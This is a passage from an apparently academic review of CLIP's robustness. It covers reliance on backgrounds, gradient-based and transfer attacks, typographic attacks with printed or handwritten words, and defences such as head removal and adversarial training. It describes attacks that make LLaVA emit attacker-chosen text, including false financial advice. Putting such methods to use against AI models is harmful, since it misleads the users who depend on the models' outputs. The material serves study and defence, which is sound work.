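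COVAR varies the background far more widely than CounterAnimal and doesn't select pictures by whether a model failed on them. But every test image has passed through an image generator, so part of the 24-point drop may come from editing flaws. Agarwal and colleagues tested only CLIP-style models, so their results can't show whether supervised models rely less on backgrounds.

*SwordBench* (2026) still interprets the accuracy drop on CounterAnimal as partial reliance on the background. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses CounterAnimal's photographs in a better-controlled test that pairs similar animals, such as the ptarmigan and the prairie chicken. A classifier is trained on one bird only in snow and the other only on grass, then tested on both birds against both backgrounds. If it relies on the background, it will systematically confuse the birds when the backgrounds are swapped,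 which general difficulty alone would not cause. However, the design requires training on labelled images, so it tests CLIP's features and not its zero-shot predictions.

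## How adversarial perturbations affect CLIP and supervised classifiers

Adversarial perturbations are designed to cause errors, whereas corruptions and unusual backgrounds cause them by accident. Researchers found more than a decade ago, well before CLIP, that supervised classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. CLIP learns from captions, which might have made it more or less vulnerable.

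### How an attack on a zero-shot classifier works

Suppose an attacker wants CLIP to misclassify an image x of class y. The usual method is to increase the cross-entropy loss over the class prompts, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that CLIP gives to the correct prompt:

$$L(\delta)=-\log p(y\mid x+\delta)$$

The probability comes from the same softmax formula as before, where u is the image embedding, v_k is the embedding of the prompt for class k, and s is CLIP's scale factor. The attacker looks for the change δ that maximizes L within the budget ε. The prompts stay fixed, so the attack works entirely through the image encoder. The procedure is the same against a supervised classifier, except that learned class weights replace the prompt embeddings.

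The gradient of L shows which way to push the image's embedding. Leaving aside that embeddings have a fixed length, it is

$$\nabla_u L=s\left(\sum_k p_k v_k-v_y\right)$$

where p_k is the probability of class k. In the earlier example, CLIP gave "dog" 87.9%, "cat" 11.9% and "truck" 0.2%. The gradient is then s times (0.119 v_cat + 0.002 v_truck − 0.121 v_dog), so the attack pushes the embedding away from "dog" and towards "cat", and almost ignores "truck". Backpropagation carries this result back through the encoder to the pixels, and gives the effect of each colour value on the loss.

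Projected gradient descent, or PGD, uses these pixel gradients in a series of small steps:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\left[\delta_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_\delta L(\delta_t)\right)\right]$$

The sign function discards the size of each gradient, so every colour value moves up or down by the same step α. The projection Π_ε then reduces any total change larger than ε to ε and keeps the colours within their valid range. With α = 1/255 and ε = 4/255, a colour value can change by the full ε after four steps.

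Using only the gradient's sign makes full use of a limit that applies to each pixel separately. If g_i is the gradient for colour value i, one step raises the loss by about α Σ|g_i|. CLIP's standard input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values, so tiny effects can add up to a large change in the loss.

PGD can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with robustness, such as a badly chosen step size. The gradient also nearly vanishes when CLIP gives the correct prompt almost all the probability, and rounding errors can then determine its signs. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, combines several attacks to avoid such failures. Its version of PGD, called APGD, adjusts the step size as it runs. It also uses a second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which in its basic form is

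$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{k\ne y}z_k}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where z_k is the score s u·v_k, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged, so a large s can't hide the gradient. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if every attack in the set fails.

Studies of CLIP often run only part of AutoAttack. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used the first two attacks with 100 steps each, while *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used only a version of APGD that targets particular wrong classes. Two results labelled "AutoAttack" may therefore come from attacks of different strength.

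### What the attacker knows

PGD needs the model's weights to compute gradients. An attacker who has the weights is called a white-box attacker. White-box attacks are a realistic threat to CLIP because OpenAI published its weights.

*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to attack a model without access to its weights. In a query attack, the attacker submits many slight variations of an image and estimates the gradient from the changes in the model's output. In a transfer attack, the attacker runs a method such as PGD on a substitute model and hopes that the altered image also fools the target. Transfer attacks use fewer resources and are harder to detect because they don't need a long series of suspicious queries, but their success depends heavily on the choice of substitute.

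### CLIP and supervised models under the same attacks

Wang and colleagues tested all three kinds of attacker in their RoZ benchmark, using 1,000 ImageNet validation images and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Attackers with access to the weights nearly always succeeded. Twelve steps of BIM, a basic form of PGD, reduced every CLIP model to 0% accuracy and every supervised model to 2.1% or less.

Both kinds of model failed that test, so to compare them the team also looked for the smallest change that fools each one. They used DeepFool, which repeatedly estimates where the nearest class boundary lies and moves the image towards it. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the median change was 0.0002 for CLIP's ResNet-50 and 0.0020 for the supervised ResNet-50. For ViT-B/16, it was 0.0009 for CLIP and 0.0040 for the supervised model.

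With every encoder, a smaller change was enough to fool CLIP than the supervised model, but the tenfold difference for ResNet-50 is probably an overestimate. With BIM, the difference was only twofold, with medians of 0.001 for CLIP and 0.002 for the supervised model. Wang and colleagues also took the median over all images. If they counted images that a model already misclassified as needing no change, this would lower CLIP's median more, because CLIP misclassifies about 40% of ImageNet and the supervised model only 24%. An ordinary image file also can't store a change smaller than 1/255, or 0.0039, which is larger than either ResNet's median.

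The table shows accuracy under weaker attackers. NES is a query attack, and the transfer column averages accuracy over four attacks. The shares in brackets are relative to clean accuracy on the full validation set.

| Image encoder | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under NES (share kept) | Accuracy under transfer attacks (share kept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 76.1 | 57.9 (76%) | 52.0 (68%) |
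| | CLIP | 59.9 | 30.5 (51%) | 52.9 (88%) |
| ResNet-101 | Supervised | 76.2 | 57.5 (75%) | 48.7 (64%) |
| | CLIP | 62.3 | 36.2 (58%) | 55.4 (89%) |
| ViT-B/32 | Supervised | 78.7 | 72.0 (91%) | 76.6 (97%) |
| | CLIP | 63.4 | 41.0 (65%) | 61.6 (97%) |
| ViT-B/16 | Supervised | 84.2 | 75.5 (90%) | 79.4 (94%) |
| | CLIP | 66.9 | 42.8 (64%) | 63.2 (94%) |
| ResNet-50x16 | CLIP | 70.7 | 49.0 (69%) | 63.1 (89%) |

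The NES results are RoZ's best evidence that CLIP is more fragile than supervised classifiers on ImageNet. CLIP's lower clean accuracy explains only part of the gap, since CLIP also keeps a smaller share of that accuracy under attack with every encoder. Even the ResNet-50x16, which is only 5 points behind the supervised ResNet-50 on clean images, is 9 points behind under NES. The attacks ran for only 12 rounds, and more rounds would probably lower all the scores.

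Under the transfer attacks, CLIP's ResNets match or beat the supervised ResNets despite much lower clean accuracy, but this may reflect the choice of substitute model. The substitute, a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, shares its training data and general design with the supervised ResNets, so perturbations that fool it are likely to fool them too. Among the vision transformers, which differ from the substitute in design, CLIP and the supervised models keep the same share of their accuracy. Huang, Erfani and colleagues found more generally that perturbations made on convolutional encoders transfer poorly to transformers. A fairer comparison would add a CLIP model as a second substitute.

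The ranking is also less consistent on CIFAR-10, where the supervised models were networks trained on ImageNet and given a new final layer. Under the NES attack, CLIP's ResNet-50 was more accurate than the supervised one (17.7% vs. 1.1%), but CLIP's ViT-B/32 was less accurate than its supervised counterpart (61.1% vs. 87.3%).

The supervised ViT-B/16's 91.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BIM looks wrong, because the same model fell to 0% under DeepFool with a median change of only 0.0026. That change is far below the budget of 8/255 (0.031), so BIM must have failed for technical reasons. The error makes the supervised models look more robust than they are.

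### Undefended CLIP at smaller budgets

A budget of 8/255 is much larger than an attacker needs to fool CLIP. Several recent studies of defences, including Fu's *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026), also tested the original models at smaller budgets. In the table below, the attackers had access to the weights, and accuracies are averaged over each study's datasets.

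| Study | Image encoder | Budget | Attack | Datasets | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu | ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | PGD, 10 steps | 9 | 59.6 | 2.4 |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | PGD, 10 steps | 16 | 60.5 | 3.3 |
| | ViT-B/16 | 1/255 | PGD, 10 steps | 16 | 63.6 | 1.0 |
| | ViT-L/14 | 1/255 | PGD, 10 steps | 16 | 69.8 | 1.7 |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 2/255 | Two AutoAttack attacks | 13 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
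| *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting* | ViT-B/16 | 4/255 | PGD, 100 steps | 8 | 61.4 | 0.0 |

Changing each colour value by at most one step out of 255 therefore removes almost all of CLIP's accuracy, and using the larger encoder does not meaningfully reduce the loss. Most of the remaining accuracy comes from a few datasets. In Fu's comparison, CLIP kept 14.7% on Caltech101, a set of common objects, and 3% or less on the other eight. The highest robust accuracy for the ViT-B/16 was 7.4%, on a set of tissue images with only two classes. CLIP does no better than chance on that set even without an attack.

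Robustness to natural shifts doesn't protect a model from adversarial perturbations. When Schlarmann and colleagues attacked a ViT-L/14, its accuracy fell from 87.9% to 0.0% on ImageNet-R and from 59.6% to 0.1% on ImageNet-Sketch. The attacker doesn't need to know the correct class. Wang, Zhang and colleagues included attacks that ignore the labels, and with a budget of 4/255 these reduced the ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet to 0.1% or less.

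Supervised transformers might do better than CLIP's at a budget of 1/255. In RoZ, the median change BIM needed to fool them was 0.004, or about 1/255, compared with 0.001 for CLIP's transformers. With a budget of 1/255, BIM would therefore fail to fool a supervised transformer on roughly half the images, though BIM is a fairly weak attack. If supervised transformers do hold up better at 1/255, RoZ's budget of 8/255 hid a real difference between the two kinds of model.

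### Perturbations that transfer between CLIP models

The attacks described so far compute a separate perturbation for each image. Huang, Erfani and colleagues instead looked for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that causes errors when added to almost any image. They optimised it on a pool of public CLIP-style encoders, then tested it on nine others at a budget of 12/255. The nine included five of OpenAI's models as well as newer ones such as SigLIP, EVA-CLIP and MetaCLIP.

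The pattern removed on average 63% of the models' accuracy on ImageNet and 88% on CIFAR-10. The loss on ImageNet rose with the number of substitute encoders, from 31% with one to 56% with 16 and 63% with 64. CLIP's apparent resistance to transfer attacks in RoZ is therefore unlikely to hold when the substitutes are other CLIP models, although the larger budget here also makes the attack easier.

The same weakness affects systems that use CLIP's image encoder to give a language model visual input. Schlarmann and colleagues studied two of them, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which have different language models but the same CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder. They altered photographs to worsen OpenFlamingo's captions, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, and gave the same photographs to LLaVA. LLaVA's caption score fell from 115.5 to 25.5. Photographs altered to attack LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7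 to 8.3. Replacing the shared encoder with an adversarially trained one made these particular images ineffective.

An attacker who has the model's weights can also control what such a system writes. With perturbations limited to 2/255, Schlarmann and colleagues made LLaVA produce a sentence of their choice in all 150 attempts, including false financial advice. The attack used up to 10,000 steps per image and was much less successful with 500, so a shorter test would have understated LLaVA's vulnerability.

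The universal perturbation was weaker but needed no access to the target system. It cut the caption scores of two vision-language models on the COCO photo collection, by 30% for LLaVA and 64% for BLIP-2.

### Visible changes with no size limit

CLIP-style models look better relative to supervised classifiers when the changes to the images are large and do not depend on the model. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models on images with overlaid coloured shapes, pasted objects or random disturbances, and on images from ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. They counted an attack as successful if it made a model misclassify an image the model had classified correctly. The average success rate was 27.9% for contrastive models, which include CLIP and SigLIP 2, and 34.3% for supervised models.

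Zimmerli and colleagues call these changes black-box attacks, but they are closer to corruption tests, because nothing searches for the change that most harms a given model. The gap may also have little to do with contrastive training. Their fitted trend predicts 3.16 points less attack success for each tenfold increase in training images. Going from ImageNet's 1.28 million images to the 400 million in OpenAI's collection would then lower it by about 8 points, which is more than the observed gap of 6.4. (The trend itself partly reflects model size, since the models with more data also tended to be larger.)

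### Why CLIP is fragile

The accuracy of both CLIP and supervised classifiers collapses under a strong attack, but on ImageNet a smaller perturbation generally seems to be enough to fool CLIP. Wang and colleagues suggest that CLIP is fragile because its pre-training includes no adversarial examples. Ordinary supervised training doesn't include them either, so this can't explain why CLIP would be more fragile than supervised classifiers.

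Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a reason for the collapse of both. They consider the set of all possible inputs that a model confidently assigns to a class, and estimate how many dimensions this set has. To sample it, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the model is confident. If λ_j is the variance of the samples along their j-th principal direction, the effective number of dimensions is

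$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

The effective dimension, d, equals 1 if the samples vary along a single direction, and equals the number of directions if they vary equally along all of them. For CLIP's ViT-B/32, d was over 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, while real photographs of the same kinds of scene had a d of only about 20. Using a meaningless string of letters as the prompt gave about the same result as using "a photo of a bedroom". If every class spreads out in nearly every direction, any image is close to the region of some wrong class.

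As evidence for this theory, Salvatore and colleagues found that across 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional classes. The most robust had about 250 effective dimensions, compared with 3,060 for a standard network. But this correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because a high dimension may just restate that small changes are enough to fool the model. The samples start as noise, which already varies in every direction, and if the model assigns them to the class after slight changes, they keep almost all of that variation. The theory also doesn't explain why CLIP should be more fragile than supervised classifiers, since a supervised ResNet-50 had over 130,000 dimensions too.

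Another explanation, specific to CLIP-style models, is the gap between image and text embeddings. *Mind the Gap* (2022) showed that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions, even though training is supposed to bring matching pairs together. The gap exists before training, and the contrastive loss preserves it. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* that, under certain conditions, a smaller gap makes predictions more stable when random noise disturbs the text embeddings. They also made real models more stable by shifting all the text embeddings towards the image embeddings.

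Their own mathematics suggests that this repair would not stop an attack on the image. They shift every class embedding v_k by the same vector w, chosen so that w·v_k has the same value c for every class. For any image embedding z, the squared distance to class k becomes

$$\|z-v_k-w\|^2=\|z-v_k\|^2-2\,w\cdot z+2c+\|w\|^2$$

The added terms are the same for every class, so the nearest class doesn't change and the repair doesn't reduce clean accuracy. The nearest class also stays the same when z comes from an attacked image, so an attack that succeeded before the shift would still succeed after it. Chowers and colleagues tested noise, rounding of the embeddings and rephrased text, but not adversarial images.

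The gap may still help explain a weakness other than sensitivity to tiny changes in a photograph. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) describes artificial images that match many unrelated captions. Even a good caption has a fairly low cosine similarity with its photograph, so an artificial image can score higher. SigLIP has this weakness too.

The strongest reason to expect CLIP to differ from supervised models under attack is that their training arranges classes differently. Supervised training puts all pictures of dogs close together, while contrastive training without labels also pushes pictures of different dogs apart. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022) measured this in image-only models on CIFAR-10. The average distance between classes was 1.98 times the distance within a class after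 supervised training, but only 1.19 times after contrastive training, and the contrastive model lost more accuracy under attack. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) found that adding label information to contrastive training improves robustness, which is consistent with this explanation.

CLIP's captions also distinguish between members of a class, which may make CLIP easier to attack. Xue and colleagues credit this same property with helping under distribution shift. But the evidence comes from models without a text encoder, and CLIP could also be vulnerable because its lower clean accuracy places more of its images close to a class boundary. Attacking the caption-trained and label-trained models from Fang and colleagues' ImageNet-Captions experiment would test the effect of captions more directly.

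## Written words that mislead CLIP

Some attacks on CLIP need no computation. If someone puts a note reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as an iPod. Researchers call this a typographic attack. It is plainly visible, unlike a pixel-level attack, and it exploits CLIP's ability to read, which ordinary supervised classifiers lack.

### How CLIP learns to read

CLIP learns to read as a by-product of matching images to captions. Web captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as the name on a shop sign or the title of a book. Many captions in a training batch may mention a book, but probably only one gives the right title, so reading the cover helps CLIP pick the correct caption. An ImageNet classifier gains little from reading because it only has to label the image "book jacket".

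Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) looked for the effects of this training inside the image encoder. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, they describe single neurons that respond to a concept both as a picture and as a written word. One neuron in the ResNet-50x4 responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and an image of the word "spider". Their explanation is that the text encoder naturally groups words by topic. The image encoder has to develop similar topic features to match the text embeddings, and these features respond to anything related to the topic, including its name.

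A written word can therefore push the image embedding in the same direction as the object it names. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same work, describes a "finance" neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Printing dollar signs over a photograph of a dog can make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank.

To measure how often such attacks succeed, Goh and colleagues printed a text eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

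| Printed text | Intended wrong class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

These cases favour the attacker because the team searched for texts that worked well. The results come from linear classifiers fitted to CLIP's image features, so badly worded prompts can't have caused the errors.

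A printed word can dominate CLIP's prediction even when its cosine similarity to the image is only slightly higher than the correct label's. In one example, CLIP assigned 95.5% to "iPod" and 0.2% to "meerkat" for an image of a meerkat with "iPod" printed over it. With CLIP's scale factor at 100, a difference of about 0.062 in cosine similarity would produce that ratio.

Goh and colleagues compare the attack to the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name the colour a word is printed in when the word names a different colour. CLIP can't take longer over a hard image, and it makes many errors instead. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) examined this comparison further and found that CLIP also has trouble treating black, white and grey as colours, so reading may not explain every error on images of colour words.

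### Wrong class names on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

For their RoZ benchmark, Wang and colleagues built two test sets from Goh and colleagues' method. ImageNet-T contains all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, each with the name of a randomly chosen wrong class printed on it eight times. CIFAR-10-T does the same with the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, but with the name printed four times because the images are small. The "follows word" columns show how often the model predicted the printed class.

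| Image encoder | Training | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet-T accuracy | ImageNet-T, follows word | CIFAR-10-T accuracy | CIFAR-10-T, follows word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 76.13 | 68.66 | 0.03 | 13.90 | 8.16 |
| | CLIP | 59.85 | 22.61 | 40.42 | 0.22 | 99.40 |
| ViT-B/32 | Supervised | 78.73 | 75.03 | 0.02 | 65.12 | 3.73 |
| | CLIP | 63.40 | 45.06 | 13.07 | 17.08 | 77.47 |
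| ViT-B/16 | Supervised | 84.20 | 80.05 | 0.02 | 67.42 | 2.10 |
| | CLIP | 66.94 | 45.59 | 25.07 | 9.51 | 89.84 |

On ImageNet-T, the supervised models lose 4 to 7 points but almost never predict the printed class, presumably because the letters just hide part of the object. CLIP loses 18 to 37 points. Most of the accuracy gap between the two kinds of model comes from the printed words, though part of it existed before the attack. CLIP-Auto's automatically optimised prompts don't help, and with the ResNet-50 they raise the share of predictions that match the printed class to 44.86%.

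Low resolution makes the attack much stronger. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so legible text covers much of the object. The supervised ResNet-50 can't read, but its accuracy still falls to 13.9%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. It chooses the printed class 8.2% of the time, compared with the 9.6% expected if its errors were unrelated to the text and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. It fails because it can no longer recognise the object. CLIP has the same difficulty, but it can also read the printed word, which matches one of the options.

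Besides resolution, the number of classes and their names probably contribute to the difference between the two test sets. CIFAR-10 has ten classes with short, common names such as "dog" and "ship", so CLIP can identify the right option even if it reads the word only roughly. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including some with longer, less common names such as "mortarboard" and "lorikeet". Wang and colleagues did not test these effects separately.

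### Handwritten notes in real photographs

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested a more realistic attack than printing text eight times over a picture. The researchers used 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. They also made two copies of each photograph, one with the writing covered up and one with the word typed onto the note by computer.

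The model chooses between two labels, the object and the written word, so every wrong answer is the written word. Across 99 CLIP-style models, the handwritten notes lowered accuracy by about 26 points on average and the typed ones by about 36. Computer-made attacks thus identify the same weakness as real ones but exaggerate it for CLIP-style models, although Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that they are a good substitute. Among models with over 90% accuracy on the covered notes, an average of 154 photographs fooled the model only when the word was typed, and 18 only when it was handwritten.

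| Image encoder | Training data | Writing covered | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 96.5 | 60.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 97.6 | 39.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 99.1 | 40.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 98.5 | 74.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7 | 69.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 99.1 | 62.5 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 99.4 | 70.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | CommonPool, filtered by text | 98.4 | 91.8 |
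| ViT-B/16 | CommonPool, filtered by CLIP | 98.5 | 71.2 |
| ViT-B/16 (SigLIP) | WebLI | 99.2 | 81.4 |

OpenAI's models are among the most easily misled by written words. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 labels the image with the word on the note 60% of the time, compared with 31% for the same architecture trained on LAION-2B.

Models trained on CommonPool, the raw web collection behind DataComp, get the best results, but these call for caution because the CommonPool models in the table processed only about 1 billion training pairs (counting repeats), compared with 34 billion for the LAION-2B model with the same encoder. The smallest CommonPool models, trained on 13 million pairs, score about 74% with or without the writing. The notes don't affect them because they have hardly learned to read, and they are also poor at recognising objects.

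Filtering matters even when the amount of training is the same. Keeping pairs whose captions relate to ImageNet's classes gives 91.8%, whereas keeping pairs that an OpenAI CLIP model rates as good matches gives 71.2%. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the filter passes on the rating model's weakness. The filter probably favours pictures that have their caption written in them. Strict filtering doesn't always help. DataComp-1B, which made CLIP less sensitive to backgrounds in the CounterAnimal test, gives a ViT-L/14 only 60.4% here, slightly less than LAION-2B does.

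Smaller patches usually make the attack stronger. A ViT-B/16 divides the picture into patches 16 pixels wide instead of 32, which should make small letters easier to read. Among OpenAI's models, this change alone lowers the score by 21 points. The number of parameters has no clear effect, and the very large ViT-bigG does better than several smaller models with the same patch size. Larger notes also fool the models more often.

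SigLIP models also do well, but their training method is less clearly the reason. Westerhoff and colleagues compared two pairs of CLIP and SigLIP models with the same training data. SigLIP was 12 points better in the larger pair and only 1 point better in the smaller.

### Larger vision-language models

Westerhoff and colleagues also tested systems such as LLaVA, which answer questions about pictures, by asking which of the two entities the photograph showed. The LLaVA models they tested all use OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, which scores only 33.9% on its own.

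| Model | Writing covered | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with Llama 3, 8B | 98.1 | 39.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

Larger systems inherit the weakness, but a better language model can compensate for much of it. The 34B LLaVA scores 85% with the same image encoder as the smaller LLaVA models that are fooled, so the encoder's output must still contain enough information to identify the object. A larger model is not always more robust, since the 90B Llama model does worse than the 34B LLaVA. Adding the instruction "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" made little difference.

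Replacing the encoder didn't help either. Westerhoff and colleagues trained a small LLaVA with an encoder that scores 74.8% on the handwritten notes by itself. The new system scored 45.5%, against 54.7% for the original. It also lost 7.5 points on the photographs with the writing covered, so the new encoder may have been badly integrated. They tried only one language model and did not tune the training settings.

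### Switching off the parts that read

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tried to remove CLIP's ability to read without retraining the model. They first trained simple classifiers on each layer's output to see where the encoder represents the object and the written word. Information about the object builds up gradually, while information about the word appears abruptly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the classifiers can identify the word with over 99% accuracy.

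A Vision Transformer collects information about the whole picture in a special class token, which becomes the image embedding. Components called attention heads copy information from the patches to this token. For each head h, Hufe and colleagues measured the share of its attention to the patches that falls on text:

$$T_h=\sum_x\frac{\sum_{t\in\mathrm{text}}A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_t A_{h,t}(x)}$$

Here A is the attention the class token pays to patch t in image x. The method goes through the heads in descending order of this score and switches off each one whose removal improves accuracy on images with misleading text. It stops when accuracy on ordinary images has fallen by 1 point, or when it has tried ten heads in a row without improvement.

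They also tested whether these heads cause the errors. Reducing the heads' attention to the patches weakened the attack, and increasing it made the attack stronger.

The table shows the results on 100 ImageNet classes. The last column shows how often the model, given a picture of text, picks the right word from a short list of candidates.

| Encoder | Heads removed | Ordinary images | Misleading word | Misleading word, text blurred instead | Word reading |
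|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 68.5 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 75.1 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 80.0 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 79.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 80.8 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

The defence lowers accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1 point here, and by at most 1.7 points on the other datasets, which cover food and aircraft. It lowers reading accuracy much more, by 12 to 31 points with the short word list and 9 to 20 with a longer one. It raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points on three sets of photographs with handwritten notes, which the team had not used to choose the heads.

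A simpler defence works better on the printed words. Hufe and colleagues used a text detector to find any writing and blurred it before passing the image to CLIP. This beat removing heads by 2 to 11 points for every encoder, and changed accuracy on ordinary images by at most 0.3 points. But the detector has to run on every image, while the heads only have to be removed once. An earlier method, Defense-Prefix, learns an extra token for the text prompts. With the ViT-L, it did much better than removing heads on one set of handwritten notes (83% against 61%) but worse on the other two.

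The attack matters most where a wrong answer is dangerous. On one set of skin lesion images, misleading text lowered a medical CLIP model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing some of the model's attention heads raised it to 81.4%.

Head removal may do less for systems such as LLaVA, which also use the patch outputs that the method leaves unchanged. It is also untested against an attacker who adapts to it. Hufe and colleagues consider such a test infeasible because nobody can compute gradients for a written word, but an attacker could work without gradients by trying many words, sizes and positions and keeping whatever works, much as Goh and colleagues searched for effective class names. Dreyer and colleagues found features tied to visible text among hundreds of unexpected features in CLIP, including in larger models, so removing a few attention heads may not stop all the ways written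 text influences the model.

### Is "iPod" a wrong answer?

Rohin Shah objected in the Alignment Newsletter to the idea that CLIP mistakes an apple labeled "iPod" for an iPod. He argued that CLIP may represent both the apple and the word, but select "iPod" because the task is ambiguous: the user asks it to complete a caption with a single class name. The writer Gwern Branwen replied with examples in which more careful prompts greatly reduced the effect.

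There is good evidence that CLIP uses writing in an image to classify it. The newsletter describes a test by Stanislav Fort, who added a handwritten label with the correct class to every CIFAR-10 test image. Zero-shot accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. Training rewards this behaviour because a word in a picture usually helps predict its caption.

Ambiguity doesn't explain all the errors, though. Goh and colleagues' linear classifiers learned from labelled photographs what counts as a waste container, but the word "trash" still caused them to misclassify images. CLIP also classified a dog covered in dollar signs as a piggy bank, although the picture contained neither a piggy bank nor the words "piggy bank". The smaller LLaVA models also failed when asked which entity the picture showed.

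It is therefore fair to call this a robustness failure of CLIP as an object classifier, even though its encoder correctly detects the word. Supervised models resist the attack because they can't read, so comparing CLIP with them requires more caution. GPT-4o can read and still named the object in 96.8% of the photographs with handwritten notes, so a model can resist misleading words without losing the ability to read.

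## Can adversarial training protect tasks the model was never trained on?

The standard defence against adversarial perturbations, which researchers developed for supervised classifiers, is adversarial training. At each training step, a program attacks the current model and then trains it on the attacked images. For a model with weights θ and a loss L, this means solving

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta;\,x_i+\delta_i)$$

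The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the perturbation that most increases the loss, which training approximates with a few steps of PGD. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed examples.

Unlike a supervised classifier, which only has to resist attacks on the classes it learned, CLIP has to resist attacks on classes that users choose after training. Retraining it against attacks for every new set of classes would defeat the purpose of a zero-shot model. Researchers therefore try to train it against attacks on one dataset so that it stays accurate under attack on others, such as pictures of cars, flowers or textures. They call this zero-shot adversarial robustness.

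### TeCoA: classifying attacked images

Mao, Geng and colleagues posed the problem in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022). Their method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), starts from CLIP's zero-shot classifier for ImageNet and fine-tunes the image encoder to classify attacked images correctly. Its loss is −log p(y | x + δ), which an attacker tries to increase. The text encoder and the embeddings of the 1,000 class prompts stay fixed. TeCoA is supervised adversarial training with class weights that come from text, despite the "contrastive" in its name.

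Mao and colleagues report an average gain of more than 31 points over ordinary CLIP on ImageNet and 15 other datasets. They also tried visual prompt tuning, which learns an addition to the encoder's input without changing its weights. Fine-tuning outperformed prompt tuning when training used text, but did worse without it.

Schlarmann and colleagues retested the published model, a ViT-B/32 trained at a budget of 1/255, with the first two attacks of AutoAttack. At that budget, it scored 35.8% on ImageNet and averaged 38.2% on 13 other datasets, where ordinary CLIP scores close to 0%, so the robustness carries over to new tasks. But adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy, from 62.2% to 54.6% on ImageNet and from 64.1% to 50.3% on the other datasets.

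A better training recipe removed only part of this loss, and nearly all the improvement was on ImageNet, the dataset used for training. The original recipe used two attack steps and ten passes through ImageNet. With ten attack steps, two passes and a different optimiser, TeCoA's clean accuracy on ImageNet rose to 70.3% and its robust accuracy to 53.2%. On the other datasets, clean accuracy rose by less than 3 points and robust accuracy stayed at 38.2%.

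### FARE: keeping the original embeddings

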